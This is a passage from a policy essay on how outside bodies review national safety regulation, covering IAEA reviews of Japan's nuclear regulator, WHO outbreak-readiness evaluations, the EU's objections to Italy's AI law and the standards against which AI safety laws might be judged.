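The recommendation on inspections also had no effect. The IAEA had addressed it to NISA, but the restriction was in the law, which NISA could not change. Reviewers of an AI safety law should therefore name the body that can act on each finding, whether that is the regulator, the ministry or parliament.

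Japan abolished NISA after the accident. In 2012 it created the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is not part of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016) reports that an IAEA team credited Japan with setting up the new system quickly and building the lessons of Fukushima into it. The team had 19 outside experts from 17 countries and stayed for 12 days, making it larger than the 2007 team and giving it more time. The IAEA (2016) announced that the NRA had "demonstrated its independence and transparency" but needed more skilled staff, and that Japan should amend the law to allow more effective inspections.

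Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator who assisted the 2016 team, said the 2007 mission had already raised the inspection problem and Japan had never acted on it, according to the Associated Press's *IAEA: Japan nuclear regulation should improve skills, law* (2016). The law on reactor inspections had stayed mostly the same even though parliament had replaced the regulator and tightened the safety requirements for companies.

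This time Japan did act. In August 2017 the government asked for a follow-up, which took place in January 2020. By then Japan had amended the law, and inspectors could arrive unannounced at any time (IAEA, 2020). The reviewers closed 10 of the 13 recommendations and 12 of the 13 suggestions from 2016, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Report to Japan* (2020).

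One recommendation still open was about coordination between agencies. Japan had improved coordination, but the arrangements were informal and varied by subject. AI regulators will probably have similar trouble, because responsibility for AI is often spread among a digital ministry, a privacy authority and industry regulators.

Japan still chose what the 2020 mission would review. The mission did not cover emergency planning outside nuclear sites or current activities at the wrecked Fukushima plant. But Japan also asked the team to review the transport of radioactive material, which the 2016 mission had left out. Four of the team's five new recommendations were about transport, so a government that chooses the scope of a review does not always use that power to avoid criticism.

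Another IAEA team visited Japan from 26 January to 6 February 2026, and the IAEA sent its final report on 6 May, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *2026 IRRS mission report to Japan from IAEA* (2026). In March, before the report was ready, Japan told the IAEA's governing board that the agency had observed "a highly independent regulator with clear leadership", according to the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna. Japan also promised to act on the findings. This praise is more believable than the similar verdict in 2007 because the NRA, unlike NISA, is not part of the ministry that promotes the industry. Still, a government has every reason to quote the compliments first, and after NISA, outsiders should look at how the NRA acts when a decision would cost a company money.

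### Whether the reviewers missed the problem or played it down

The simplest explanation of the 2007 report is that the reviewers missed the central defect. They judged NISA's independence largely by the minister's legal duty to put safety first, though the same minister was also responsible for promoting nuclear power. The career pattern described in their report should also have worried them. The officials whom NISA called "policy makers" joined the ministry after university and moved among its departments, often after about three years. An official whose next job might be in nuclear promotion has a reason to avoid antagonizing the people who work there.

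The experts also misjudged the relationship between NISA and the power companies. They praised the agency's "relationship management" programme, which included meetings between NISA's head and the companies' presidents, and urged more trust between the two sides. According to the parliamentary inquiry, the industry already had too much influence over the rules at the time.

But the text also suggests that at least some of the team saw part of the problem. The experts suggested that the legislation state NISA's independence more clearly, which would have been unnecessary if NISA had plainly been independent. They also wrote that the responsibilities of Japan's various nuclear bodies "seem intertwined", and they recommended that the government clarify the roles of NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. Regulators may choose such phrases to raise doubts about colleagues in another country without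 offending them. The report doesn't show what the experts said in private or whether NISA's comments softened the draft.

It seems most likely that the reviewers noticed NISA's awkward position in the ministry but gave it too little weight, and that they did not see the collusion. They had the facts they needed to give NISA's position more weight. They could have made the point a recommendation and put it in their summary, where a Japanese journalist or opposition politician might have used it.

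The collusion was much harder to find. The parliamentary commission needed legal powers and hundreds of hours of hearings, while the IAEA's experts had six days and relied on what their hosts gave them. Interviews with critics might have helped. The 2007 report mentions that company staff had reported wrongdoing to NISA under a scheme set up after a fatal accident at a fuel plant in 1999, and that some of those reports revealed false data at TEPCO. The team could have learned more from a confidential conversation with one of those people than from another presentation by officials.

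Reviewers of AI safety laws could ask to speak privately to former employees of a regulator or a frontier developer, and could choose them without the government's help. They could also ask for each draft of a rule and the companies' comments on it, to see what changed after the lobbying. If the government refused, the reviewers could publish the refusal. An IAEA team usually has no comparable way to show what it could not see.

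It is less certain that a tougher report would have prevented the accident. Japan did nothing about the recommendation on inspections, one of the report's clearest, and might have treated a blunt paragraph about independence the same way. Better rules might not have been enough either. Morimoto and Sawada blamed the regulator for leaving preparations for a long loss of power to the companies, but they accepted that the accident might have happened even if those preparations had been compulsory.

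The inspection recommendation is also the best evidence that reviews can help. Much the same advice failed in 2007 but succeeded after 2016, when a new regulator wanted stronger powers and the public had seen what a weak one could lead to. The 2016 team had also addressed its advice to the authorities that could change the law. The accident created most of the political support, but the reviewers gave the new regulator a specific legal change to ask for. Similarly, the Venice Commission's advice to Malta and the OECD's advice to Britain became useful once scandals had weakened opposition to reform.

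### How much one case can show

Japan's experience shows that a captured regulator can pass a review by competent experts using a detailed standard, but not how often this happens. People study the 2007 report because an accident followed. Captured regulators elsewhere may have received equally favourable reports and had no accident. Missions to other countries may also have led to repairs that prevented accidents without anyone knowing.

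Even an unreliable review can be useful. Suppose that 10 of 100 regulators are captured, and that reviewers detect half of them and never accuse an honest one. Ninety-five regulators would get a clean report, and five of those would be captured, so a clean report would reduce the chance that a given regulator was captured from 10 percent to about 5 percent. A neighbouring country would still be unwise to stop checking for itself. If reviewers detected only one captured regulator in ten, the chance would fall only to about 9 percent, and a clean report would offer almost no reassurance.

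Nobody knows what share of safety problems IAEA reviews detect. Estimating how well the reviews predict safety would require comparing the findings for many countries with what happened to them afterwards, but nuclear accidents are too rare for that, and the IAEA does not grade countries. Public health offers a better test, because reviewers had scored more than 100 countries on their readiness for outbreaks before COVID-19 reached nearly all of them within a few months.

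### Health reviews and the COVID-19 pandemic

The International Health Regulations, a treaty with 196 parties, require countries to be able to detect and respond to dangerous outbreaks. At first, governments mostly reported on their own capacities. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa exposed how poorly some countries could do this, the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced the Joint External Evaluation in 2016.

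The WHO's procedure is close to the IAEA's. A government volunteers and assesses itself, and then a team of foreign experts and staff from international organisations visits for about a week. Unlike in the IAEA's reviews, the visitors and their hosts agree on a score from 1 to 5 for each of about fifty indicators in 19 areas, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response. Legislation is one of these areas, so the reviewers look at the law as part of a much larger system.

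In a 2020 paper in *Epidemiology and Infection*, Haider and colleagues compared the scores with the early course of the pandemic. The scores poorly predicted how soon a country detected its first case or how many of its people had died by July 2020. The share of the population aged 65 or over predicted deaths much better.

A larger study, published in *The Lancet* in 2022 by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021 and adjusted for factors such as age that governments could not quickly change. Measures of preparedness, including the Joint External Evaluation, had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another tended to have fewer infections. The United States, the best-known example of the mismatch between preparedness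 scores and outcomes, received high marks in its 2016 evaluation and then lost more than a million people to COVID-19, with a higher death rate than most other rich countries.

These results are bad for the evaluations, but they are not conclusive. Countries with good laboratories find and record more deaths, so a well-prepared country can look worse than one that misses most of its deaths. Rich countries with many international travellers also tended to be hit early. In a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, Ledesma and colleagues corrected for some of these problems by using estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, and adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had lower mortality. That index is a separate ranking based on public information, but its scores correlate closely with those of the Joint External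 Evaluation. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, which is a reason for caution, but their corrections for age and undercounting were sensible.

The Joint External Evaluation may also be a better guide to ordinary outbreaks than to a pandemic. In a 2022 paper in *PLOS Global Public Health*, Jain and colleagues found that countries with higher scores had fewer deaths from communicable diseases before the pandemic, but not fewer from COVID-19. Reviewers can check whether a country has laboratories and trained staff, which are enough to contain many familiar diseases, but they can't easily tell whether a president will listen to the health ministry or whether people will follow its advice.

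The same difficulty would be worse for reviewers of AI safety laws. They could check whether a regulator receives incident reports, has people who can test a model and has the power to order a company to stop. Those checks would probably help them predict how the regulator would handle ordinary failures, but would be much less useful for predicting whether a minister would let it suspend a popular product, or one the army was using, in the first serious emergency.

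An exercise would be a partial remedy, and the WHO already recommends simulations alongside its evaluations. An AI review team could give the regulator an invented case in which a company reports on a Friday evening that a widely used model is helping people attack hospital computers. The team would record who answered, how long the regulator took to get access to the model, and whether the minister's office tried to delay an order. A good result would prove little, because officials would know it was a test and would behave better than usual. But if nobody could establish who had the power to sign the order, the reviewers would have found a serious defect without waiting for an accident.

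## External reviews of national AI laws and policies so far

The clearest example of outsiders reviewing a national AI law comes from Italy. In 2024 the Italian government sent its AI bill to the European Commission, the EU's executive body, which objected to much of it. The Italian parliament then rewrote or deleted several of the clauses. The European Commission, which is unrelated to the Venice Commission, could take Italy to court if it ignored the objections. It also judged only whether the bill fitted the EU's AI Act, not whether it would make anyone safer.

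### Why Italy had to show its bill to Brussels

An EU directive of 2015 requires member states to notify the Commission of draft rules on products and online services before adopting them. This is meant to catch national rules that would obstruct trade inside the EU. As Burelli (2025) explained in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, the government sends the draft with its reasons and must then wait three months, known as the standstill period, before adopting it.

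The Commission and the other member states can comment while the government waits. If one of them thinks the rule would create a barrier, it can send a "detailed opinion", which extends the standstill to four or six months in total, depending on the kind of rule. The government must then report how it intends to respond to the objections. It has a strong reason to follow the procedure, because the EU's Court of Justice has held that national courts must refuse to apply such a rule against a company if the government never notified it or adopted it before the standstill ended.

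Italy notified the European Commission of its AI bill on 2 August 2024, according to Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*. The EU's AI Act had come into force the day before. The government had introduced the bill that spring, before EU governments gave the AI Act their final approval, so its drafters were trying to complement a regulation that was not yet law. The Commission replied in early November, as the initial three-month period was ending, with detailed opinion C(2024) 7814. It warned that Italy might face infringement proceedings, which can end in the Court of Justice, if the final text disregarded its objections.

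The standstill solves a problem the Venice Commission had in Serbia, where reviewers saw the amendments only after parliament had passed them. Italy's Senate had already received the objections when it voted on 20 March 2025, more than seven months after the notification.

The procedure is less open than the Venice Commission's. Outsiders learned what the opinion contained largely from parliamentary papers, so accounts of it differ. The Hermes Center (2025), an Italian digital rights group, relied on papers from a Senate committee. Burelli and Agrati, both EU lawyers at the University of Milan, worked from a record of the Chamber of Deputies and wrote that the opinion formally concerned two articles, on data centres and on labels for AI-generated content. Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation*, by lawyers who follow the bill for clients, describes objections to nearly all the bill's main points.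 Most likely, only those two articles contained technical rules that Italy had to notify, and the Commission added remarks on the rest. If so, the remarks had less legal weight than the formal objections, although a government would be unwise to ignore either.

### What the Commission objected to, and what changed

| Subject | The government's bill | The text after the Senate's changes | Did Italy accept the objection? |
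|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Its own, broader definition of an AI model | A reference to the AI Act's definitions | Yes |
| AI-generated content | A visible "IA" mark at the start and end of programmes | No article on the subject | Yes |
| Patients | A right to know that doctors use AI, what its benefits are and how it reaches decisions | A right to know that doctors use AI | Yes |
| Courts | AI only for organising work and for legal research | Judges must decide on the law, the facts and the evidence themselves | Mostly |
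| Data centres | Public buyers are to favour suppliers that keep "critical" data in Italy | Public buyers may favour suppliers that keep "strategic" data in Italy | Partly |
| Professions | Lawyers, accountants and others may use AI only for supporting tasks | Nearly the same, in slightly softer words | Barely |
| Regulators | Two government agencies | The same two agencies | No |

The Commission also asked for an explicit link to the AI Act. The government's early draft said only that courts and officials should interpret the law in line with EU law. The text that the Senate sent to the Camera dei Deputati (2025) names the AI Act, as does the final statute, Law 132 of September 2025. According to Baker Botts' *Italy's AI Law*, the statute's implementing decrees may not impose duties beyond those in the AI Act.

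The labelling article is the best evidence that the opinion made a difference. It would have required broadcasters and streaming services to mark AI content more conspicuously than the AI Act does, and video platforms to let users flag it. As late as November 2024, senators were considering an amendment that would also have required providers to track the sources used to train their systems. Four months later the Senate deleted the article. Lawmakers who had been moving towards stricter rules are unlikely to have changed direction so quickly without the objection.

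Lawyers disagreed about how much else Italy had accepted. The day after the Senate's vote, ADVANT Nctm concluded in *Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2025) that only the problem with definitions was solved. Agrati compared the versions article by article and found that the senators had also reduced the duties towards patients and loosened the clause on courts. Agrati's comparison is more convincing because it quotes the wording before and after. ADVANT Nctm was more accurate on the professions, since the new wording still limits AI to supporting tasks.

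Even some of the accepted points were only partly resolved. An amendment would have let public buyers favour data centres anywhere in the EU, removing the national preference. The Senate instead changed "are to be favoured" to "may be favoured", which Agrati thought still encouraged officials to discriminate. Agrati also worried that officials might misread a clause under which the AI Act governs whatever the Italian law does not expressly cover. They might think the Italian law comes first, although EU regulations apply directly and override national statutes.

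Burelli had predicted most of this in February 2025, writing that Parliament would follow the Commission on the two formally contested articles and probably on the definitions, but would likely keep milder versions of the clauses on health and the courts because they mattered more politically. Political considerations had also been the main obstacle to following GRECO's advice on political donations.

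By a rough count, Italy accepted at least half of the objections in the table, while governments acted on only about one in five Venice Commission opinions. The comparison is unfair to the Venice Commission because Italy had agreed to obey the AI Act, risked a court case, and was still drafting its law, so accepting an objection caused it little harm beyond some embarrassment.

### Most of the objections asked Italy to require less

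In its opinion on Italy's AI law, the European Commission wanted fewer labels, shorter notices to patients, and no limits on AI that the AI Act does not class as high-risk. Italy was doing what EU lawyers call "gold-plating", adding national requirements on top of EU ones, which fragments the single market. Hogan Lovells read the opinion as a warning to other member states that might try it.

This makes sense as trade policy, because a company that had to follow 27 sets of labelling rules would spend a lot of money for little benefit. But the Commission only had to compare two texts, and nobody in the procedure had to ask whether a particular Italian rule protected people. Patients may be better off knowing how a system reached its diagnosis, or a long form may only confuse them. Someone reviewing the bill for safety would have looked for evidence about that.

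The AI Act therefore partly limits how strict national AI laws can be, though lawyers disagree about how much. Burelli noted that the EU's decision to make the Act a regulation suggests that member states may not add to it, but also cited a colleague who argued that it leaves them a fair amount of room to do so. If the stricter view is right, the EU would object to a member state's rules on frontier models if they were tougher than the Act's, however good the state's reasons were.

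The Commission asked Italy to do more in only one of its main objections, which concerned the independence of the country's AI authorities. The bill made two agencies responsible for AI, both of which answer to the government. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) approves the bodies that check AI systems before they go on sale, and the National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN) supervises the systems and can inspect and fine companies. According to the Hermes Center, the Commission told Italy that its AI authorities had to be as independent as an EU directive on police data requires data protection authorities to be. Under that directive, data protection authorities may not take instructions from ministers.

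Parliament left the two agencies in place. Technology's Legal Edge's *Italy passes its own law on artificial intelligence* (2025) said the choice seemed to overlook the Commission's point. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe*, AgID also has the job of promoting AI development. Japan's ministry had a similar combination of roles before the Fukushima accident, and South Korea's ministry has one now. The conflict is milder at AgID because it doesn't supervise AI systems directly, but an agency that wants Italian AI to succeed may be too quick to approve a lenient checker.

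### What the 2026 decrees changed

Law 132 left much of the detail to government decrees. In *Italy's AI framework*, Fragala describes the decree of 9 September 2026, which regulates police use of AI, introduces criminal penalties, widens companies' liability and sets up special procedures for civil lawsuits. Burelli had doubted whether Italy needed a separate set of rules on unlawful uses of AI. The government still wrote such rules, mostly in criminal and civil law, where the EU leaves member states more freedom.

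The second decree, of 7 October, concerns the regulators. The government's draft, in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), kept AgID and ACN as regulators, left the financial regulators in charge of AI in banking and insurance, and made Italy's data protection authority responsible for high-risk AI in policing, border control, justice and elections. Studio Cataldi's *L'attuazione italiana dell'AI Act* reports that the final decree, in force since 23 October, follows the same plan.

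This partly meets the Commission's objection. The data protection authority is independent of the government, and it now supervises the systems the state could use to do its citizens the most harm. The opinion was probably only part of the reason, because the AI Act itself requires an authority of that kind for those systems. An agency that answers to the government still supervises everything else outside finance.

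The draft also gave the authorities the power to demand information and to inspect companies without notice, on site or remotely. On paper, Italy's AI regulators start with a power that Japan's nuclear inspectors waited years for. A review mission could check whether ACN has staff able to use it. In July the government asked parliament to examine the draft urgently, although the two agencies and the data protection authority had not yet given their views.

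The decree does not change the EU AI Office's responsibility for general-purpose models. Italy's law mainly covers how hospitals, courts, employers and officials use AI, so the case shows how a government responds to an external review of an AI law but offers little evidence about laws on frontier developers.

Other groups of countries could copy the notification and the standstill more easily than the court that enforces them. The World Trade Organization already has a looser version, in which members notify one another of draft technical rules that could affect trade and leave time for comments. Governments could agree to send draft AI safety laws to a common secretariat and wait three months before voting. Except in an emergency, the delay would do little harm, and governments would get comments while they could still change the draft. But without something like the AI Act to cite, commenters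 could offer only their opinions, which a government in a hurry could easily ignore.

### The OECD's reviews of AI policy

The OECD published AI reviews of Germany and Egypt in 2024. These differ a good deal from its peer reviews on bribery. OECD staff did most of the work, no treaty obliged either country to take part, and neither faced a committee that could order a repeat evaluation.

The staff produced the German review under a research programme that Germany's labour ministry supports. They compared Germany with other OECD members and interviewed people in government, business and research to find out whether the country was carrying out its national AI strategy and whether the strategy was working. The subjects included research, computing infrastructure, skills and the labour market, with separate discussions of health care, the environment and public administration. The review treated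 regulation mainly as one of the conditions that help or hinder the use of AI.

The Egyptian review had a clearer standard to apply, the non-binding OECD AI Principles, which Egypt signed up to in 2021 although it is not an OECD member. It also focused mostly on strategy, investment and skills. This was reasonable because Egypt has no frontier AI developer and no AI safety law.

The effects of either review are difficult to trace. Egypt published its second national AI strategy in January 2025, less than a year after its review, and its officials may well have drawn on it. But the first strategy was more than three years old, so a new one would have been due anyway. In Germany, a new government took office in 2025 with its own plans for AI. The bribery group knows which of its recommendations to Spain remain undone because it went back and checked. If an AI review has no scheduled second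 visit, nobody will have that information.

In 2025 the OECD also published notes on how each EU member state was carrying out the Coordinated Plan on AI, a 2018 agreement that the EU revised in 2021. The plan calls on governments to invest in data and computing power, help companies bring research to market, train people, and use AI in sectors such as health and farming. It promotes AI, while the legal duties are in the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed on the day it released the revised plan. A country could therefore receive a favorable note without having a working AI regulator.

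The OECD's reviewers could examine safety laws if governments asked them to. They have access to ministries, they can compare dozens of countries, and officials are used to answering their questions. But their reviews so far have covered a different subject. Ministries are happy to provide statistics on whether a country has trained enough data scientists, but they would rather not share records that show whether a regulator challenged a powerful company.

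### UNESCO's readiness assessments

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has reviewed many more countries. Its members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI in 2021, and in 2023 UNESCO published a questionnaire, the Readiness Assessment Methodology, to assess how far a country can follow the Recommendation. The questions cover law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Dozens of governments have agreed to an assessment.

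UNESCO typically works with the government and a local expert, who gathers the answers and consults officials, companies, universities and campaign groups. UNESCO then publishes a report with recommendations. A local expert has an advantage over a foreign team visiting for six days because they know the language, the courts and the people worth talking to. But an expert who depends on the same ministries for future work may hesitate to embarrass them.

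The legal questions mostly ask whether certain laws exist, for example on data protection. This suits a country starting from nothing, but the answers give little indication of whether an AI safety law is any good. The Recommendation also dates from a year before the release of ChatGPT. It tells governments not to use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, and it asks for impact assessments, but it was not written with compute thresholds or tests for dangerous capabilities in mind.

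Chile was the first country to complete a readiness assessment, and it is the most likely case of an assessment influencing legislation. In May 2024 its government published a revised AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress. The assessment may have helped officials make the case for a law, but it seems to have contributed little to the bill's content. The bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, and seems to be modelled on it.

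Governments that want a closer reading of a bill can also ask for comments from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a security body whose members include the United States and Russia, or from legal experts at the Council of Europe, which has had its own AI convention since 2024. Both would start from human rights, so they would probably have the same strengths and blind spots as the Venice Commission.

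### Grading countries without asking them

Two 2026 studies used public information to compare countries, without an invitation from the governments. Governments have learned more about safety rules from these studies than from the OECD's and UNESCO's reviews.

Schwab and colleagues broke each country's rules into individual provisions to find out what each one requires, of whom, and whether it is binding, whereas existing databases, such as the OECD's collection of national AI policies, usually record which laws and strategies a country has. They sorted the provisions into four areas, in the order in which a danger would develop: assessing systemic risks, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities and detecting breaches, and reporting serious incidents. When they found no rule on a subject in a country, they recorded that as a result, so readers can tell a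 gap in the law from a gap in the research. People who knew the individual jurisdictions then helped check the entries.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, and eleven had provisions in all four, but only five had more than one provision in every area. A ministry could truthfully say that its country covered all four areas even if each provision was one sentence in a strategy document.

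The prohibitions covered what people do with AI systems nearly four times as often as what the systems can do, a weakness that a reader of any one law might miss. For example, a country may punish someone who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers but place no limit on a model that can do it for anyone who asks. The regulator then can't act until somebody has caused harm.

The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries, meaning the publicly verifiable arrangements they had in place as of 31 August 2026. Its 22 indicators fall under six headings and include institutions, standards and international cooperation as well as law, but exclude military AI. Most countries did relatively well on institutions and organisation, and worse on technical safety, evaluation and verification, and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent, or at most seven countries, had fairly stable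 arrangements for limiting what deployed AI systems are permitted to do. The share was also below 30 percent for governing data, supply chains and open-source models. The study also found clear gaps in emergency response, learning from incidents, and joint exercises between countries.

The two groups worked separately, chose different countries and asked different questions, yet reached similar conclusions. Governments have set up offices and published principles, but few have given anyone the means to check what developers do. The agreement is some evidence for these conclusions, particularly as one study came largely from Chinese institutions and the other from Western nonprofits. However, it is weaker evidence than it looks because both studies relied on published documents. If a regulator has an effective private arrangement with a developer, or strong formal powers that it is afraid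 to use, both studies would misjudge the country in the same way.

They also left out much of what matters most for safety. Schwab and colleagues covered only places without a frontier developer, which excluded the United States and China. France and Canada were borderline because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there. The team included such countries only because it estimated that those models fell below California's compute threshold, so a single large training run could move a country out of the group.

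Researchers who need no permission can review governments that would never invite a review, and they can publish whatever they find. The World Internet Conference was cautious even though no government had a veto over its text. Like the IAEA, it said that its assessment was not a judgement or ranking of any country. Governments don't have to reply to reviews done without their consent. Italy had to tell the Commission what it would do about each objection, but a minister whose country does badly in an academic study can ignore it.

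Both studies are too recent to have changed any law, but reviewers could already use them to save time. Before visiting a country, a team could send the ministry the provisions that Schwab and colleagues recorded and ask it to correct any mistakes. The ministry would have to explain why an entry was wrong or admit that the rule didn't exist, and the reviewers could use the visit to learn what isn't in published documents.

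## Which standards an AI law could be measured against, and whether they would be weak

The European Commission could tell Italy which clauses of its AI bill to change because it could compare them with the EU's AI Act. Reviewers of most other countries' laws would have no binding text of that kind.

South Korea's AI Basic Act does not expressly require a developer to hold back a model whose risks it cannot reduce. A reviewer could call that a gap, and the ministry could reply that it was a deliberate choice. If Korea had accepted a standard that required such a duty, the two sides would only have to check whether the act contained one. With a standard, governments also know in advance what reviewers will look for, and reviewers find it harder to criticise one country for something they let pass in another.

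A standard is precise enough to fail a law if two fair reviewers would agree that the law falls short of it. No existing standard meets that test for a whole AI safety law. Most standards for governments are too vague, and the precise standards set requirements for companies but don't cover the regulator.

| Text | Audience | Legal force | Could a law fail it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Governments, and anyone who builds or uses AI | None | Hardly ever |
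| Council of Europe convention on AI | Governments | Binding on members once in force | On oversight and remedies, but rarely on safety testing |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act | Yes, on developers' duties, but not on the regulator |
| ISO/IEC 42001, a technical standard | Any organisation that uses or builds AI | None | No |
| Joint tests by government AI institutes | Testers | None | No |

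### The OECD's principles

The OECD's members adopted the AI Principles in 2019 as part of a recommendation, which the law firm Cuatrecasas describes in *OECD updates AI principles* as non-binding but a political commitment. The principle on safety calls for AI systems that are robust and secure throughout their lives and do not pose unreasonable safety risks. Each government can decide for itself which risks are unreasonable, so every law discussed so far would probably pass, and a reviewer could fail only a country that had done almost nothing.

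The OECD doesn't seem to want to give any government a failing grade. In 2026 it told the United Nations that it was preparing "non-prescriptive guidance" and an online toolkit that governments could use to gauge how well they follow the Principles. A government that assesses itself with a flexible tool is unlikely to report that its own law is bad.

The OECD's vocabulary would be more useful to reviewers. The Council of Europe's convention defines an AI system almost exactly as the OECD does, and the OECD has also published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. If California and New York used the same definition of an incident, a reviewer could compare how many reports each state received. At present, one state might receive more reports only because it defines incidents more broadly.

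### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI, for signature in September 2024. The treaty aims to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments that join must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks AI poses to all three. They must also provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system violates.

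Most of the safety duties are qualified. Under Article 12, governments must promote the reliability of AI systems "as appropriate". Under Article 16, they must require testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". A government that required no tests could say it had not found them appropriate, and reviewers might reasonably disagree about whether it was right.

Article 26 is much firmer. It requires oversight bodies that work independently and impartially and have the powers, expertise and resources they need. Reviewers could fail a country that had no such body and would have a strong case against one whose AI ministry both promoted the industry and enforced the rules. South Korea has that arrangement but has not signed the treaty.

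The treaty also leaves out much of what an AI safety law has to cover. It excludes national defence, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This is a serious weakness for a safety review, because a developer may use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it. A reviewer could argue that the testing exception covers tests in which AI agents act against real people, but governments have not agreed on that reading.

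The treaty is weakest on private companies. Governments must apply it to their own use of AI and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, including frontier developers, each government must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Norway and the EU promised to apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) points out in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the treaty's official commentary accepts voluntary measures. A country could therefore rely partly on companies' promises and still argue that it complied.

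Each government that joins the Council of Europe's AI treaty must report to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of the treaty's members, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The text does not expressly give the Conference the power to review national laws. Ævarsdóttir (2024) regretted this omission in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the report on which the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly based its opinion. She thought the Conference could review laws anyway, because it is allowed to identify problems and make recommendations on how to apply the treaty. If she is right, these reviews could become the first standing peer review of AI laws, but the treaty doesn't provide for visits, independent assessors or penalties.

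As of December 2026 the treaty is not in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. By late October it had 21 signatures, but only the EU had ratified it, in May, after the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, according to the Parliament's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The EU's 27 member states will probably not provide the missing ratifications, because their governments agreed in the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) that only the EU itself should join. That leaves the Council of Europe's 19 other members, 15 of which have signed. If enough of them ratified before the end of December, the treaty would take effect on 1 April 2027, and the first reports would be due two years later.

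### Texts for companies and testers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most precise text available. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most large Western developers have signed, but Meta refused. The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. They must also assess the risks of cyberattacks, loss of control, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

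The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

A law could fail when measured against the code. California's SB 53 requires a report about stolen weights only if the theft led to death or injury, and reviewers would agree that the code requires more. But the code doesn't cover the regulator's powers, budget or independence, because the AI Act deals with those. A country could therefore pass by copying the whole code into a statute, even if it left enforcement to an office with one employee.

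Technical standards have the same limitation. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and auditors can certify companies against it. It doesn't specify how dangerous a model may be or set requirements for legislators. Reviewers could still check whether a law relies too heavily on such a standard, for example by accepting a management certificate as evidence that a model is safe.

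Several governments also have institutes that test AI models. In 2024, nine countries and the EU formed a network to work on common testing methods. In its first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, partly to learn how testers in different countries could get comparable results. These tests assess models rather than laws, but if the institutes agreed on how to test, for example, whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a standard could require each country's law to make developers use that method. Reviewers could then judge a law's testing rules without inventing a test themselves.

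### The lowest common denominator

Governments could instead write a new standard for AI safety laws. The usual objection is that it would be only as strong as the least willing participant would accept. This argument has three premises.

1. Governments adopt international standards by consensus, so one objection can stop a text.
2. A government objects to any text stricter than the rules it is willing to have at home.
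3. Governments would rather have a weak standard that includes everyone than a strong one that doesn't.

If all three are true, negotiators will weaken the text until the most reluctant government accepts it.

An example about deadlines for reporting incidents shows how much the decision rule matters. The 72-hour deadline is New York's and the 15-day deadline is California's, but everything else is invented. Nine countries without a deadline are negotiating a common one. Four would accept 72 hours, three would accept 15 days but nothing shorter, and two refuse any deadline. Every country would also accept a rule looser than its own limit. Ten frontier developers are based in these countries, with one in the four that would accept 72 hours, four in the three that insist on at least 15 days, and five in the two that refuse any deadline.

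| How the countries decide | Deadline | Developers with a duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all nine | None | 0 of 10 |
| Majority vote, and the two outvoted countries comply | 15 days | 10 of 10 |
| Majority vote, and the two outvoted countries ignore it | 15 days | 5 of 10 |
| Coalition of the four strictest | 72 hours | 1 of 10 |
| Coalition of seven | 15 days | 5 of 10 |

Under majority voting, a 72-hour deadline would fail by five votes to four, and a 15-day deadline would pass by seven to two. The coalition with the strictest rule covers only one developer, so a reviewer who cared about safety might prefer the weaker rule with more members. But if the four strictest countries applied their deadline to any company that sells there, as the EU does with the AI Act, they could cover all ten developers, provided the developers wanted to sell in those countries.

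Negotiators seeking consensus would be more likely to agree that companies should report serious incidents "promptly" than to leave reporting out, and all nine countries would sign. But a law that gave companies six months to report might meet that standard, because "promptly" sets no deadline.

### How governments softened the AI convention

The AI convention is the best evidence for the argument. The first draft, from June 2022, covered AI used by both public and private bodies. It also gave people affected by AI specific rights, including the right to have a human review a decision. Stoyanova compared the published drafts and found that by July 2023 negotiators had removed the direct coverage of companies and most of these rights.

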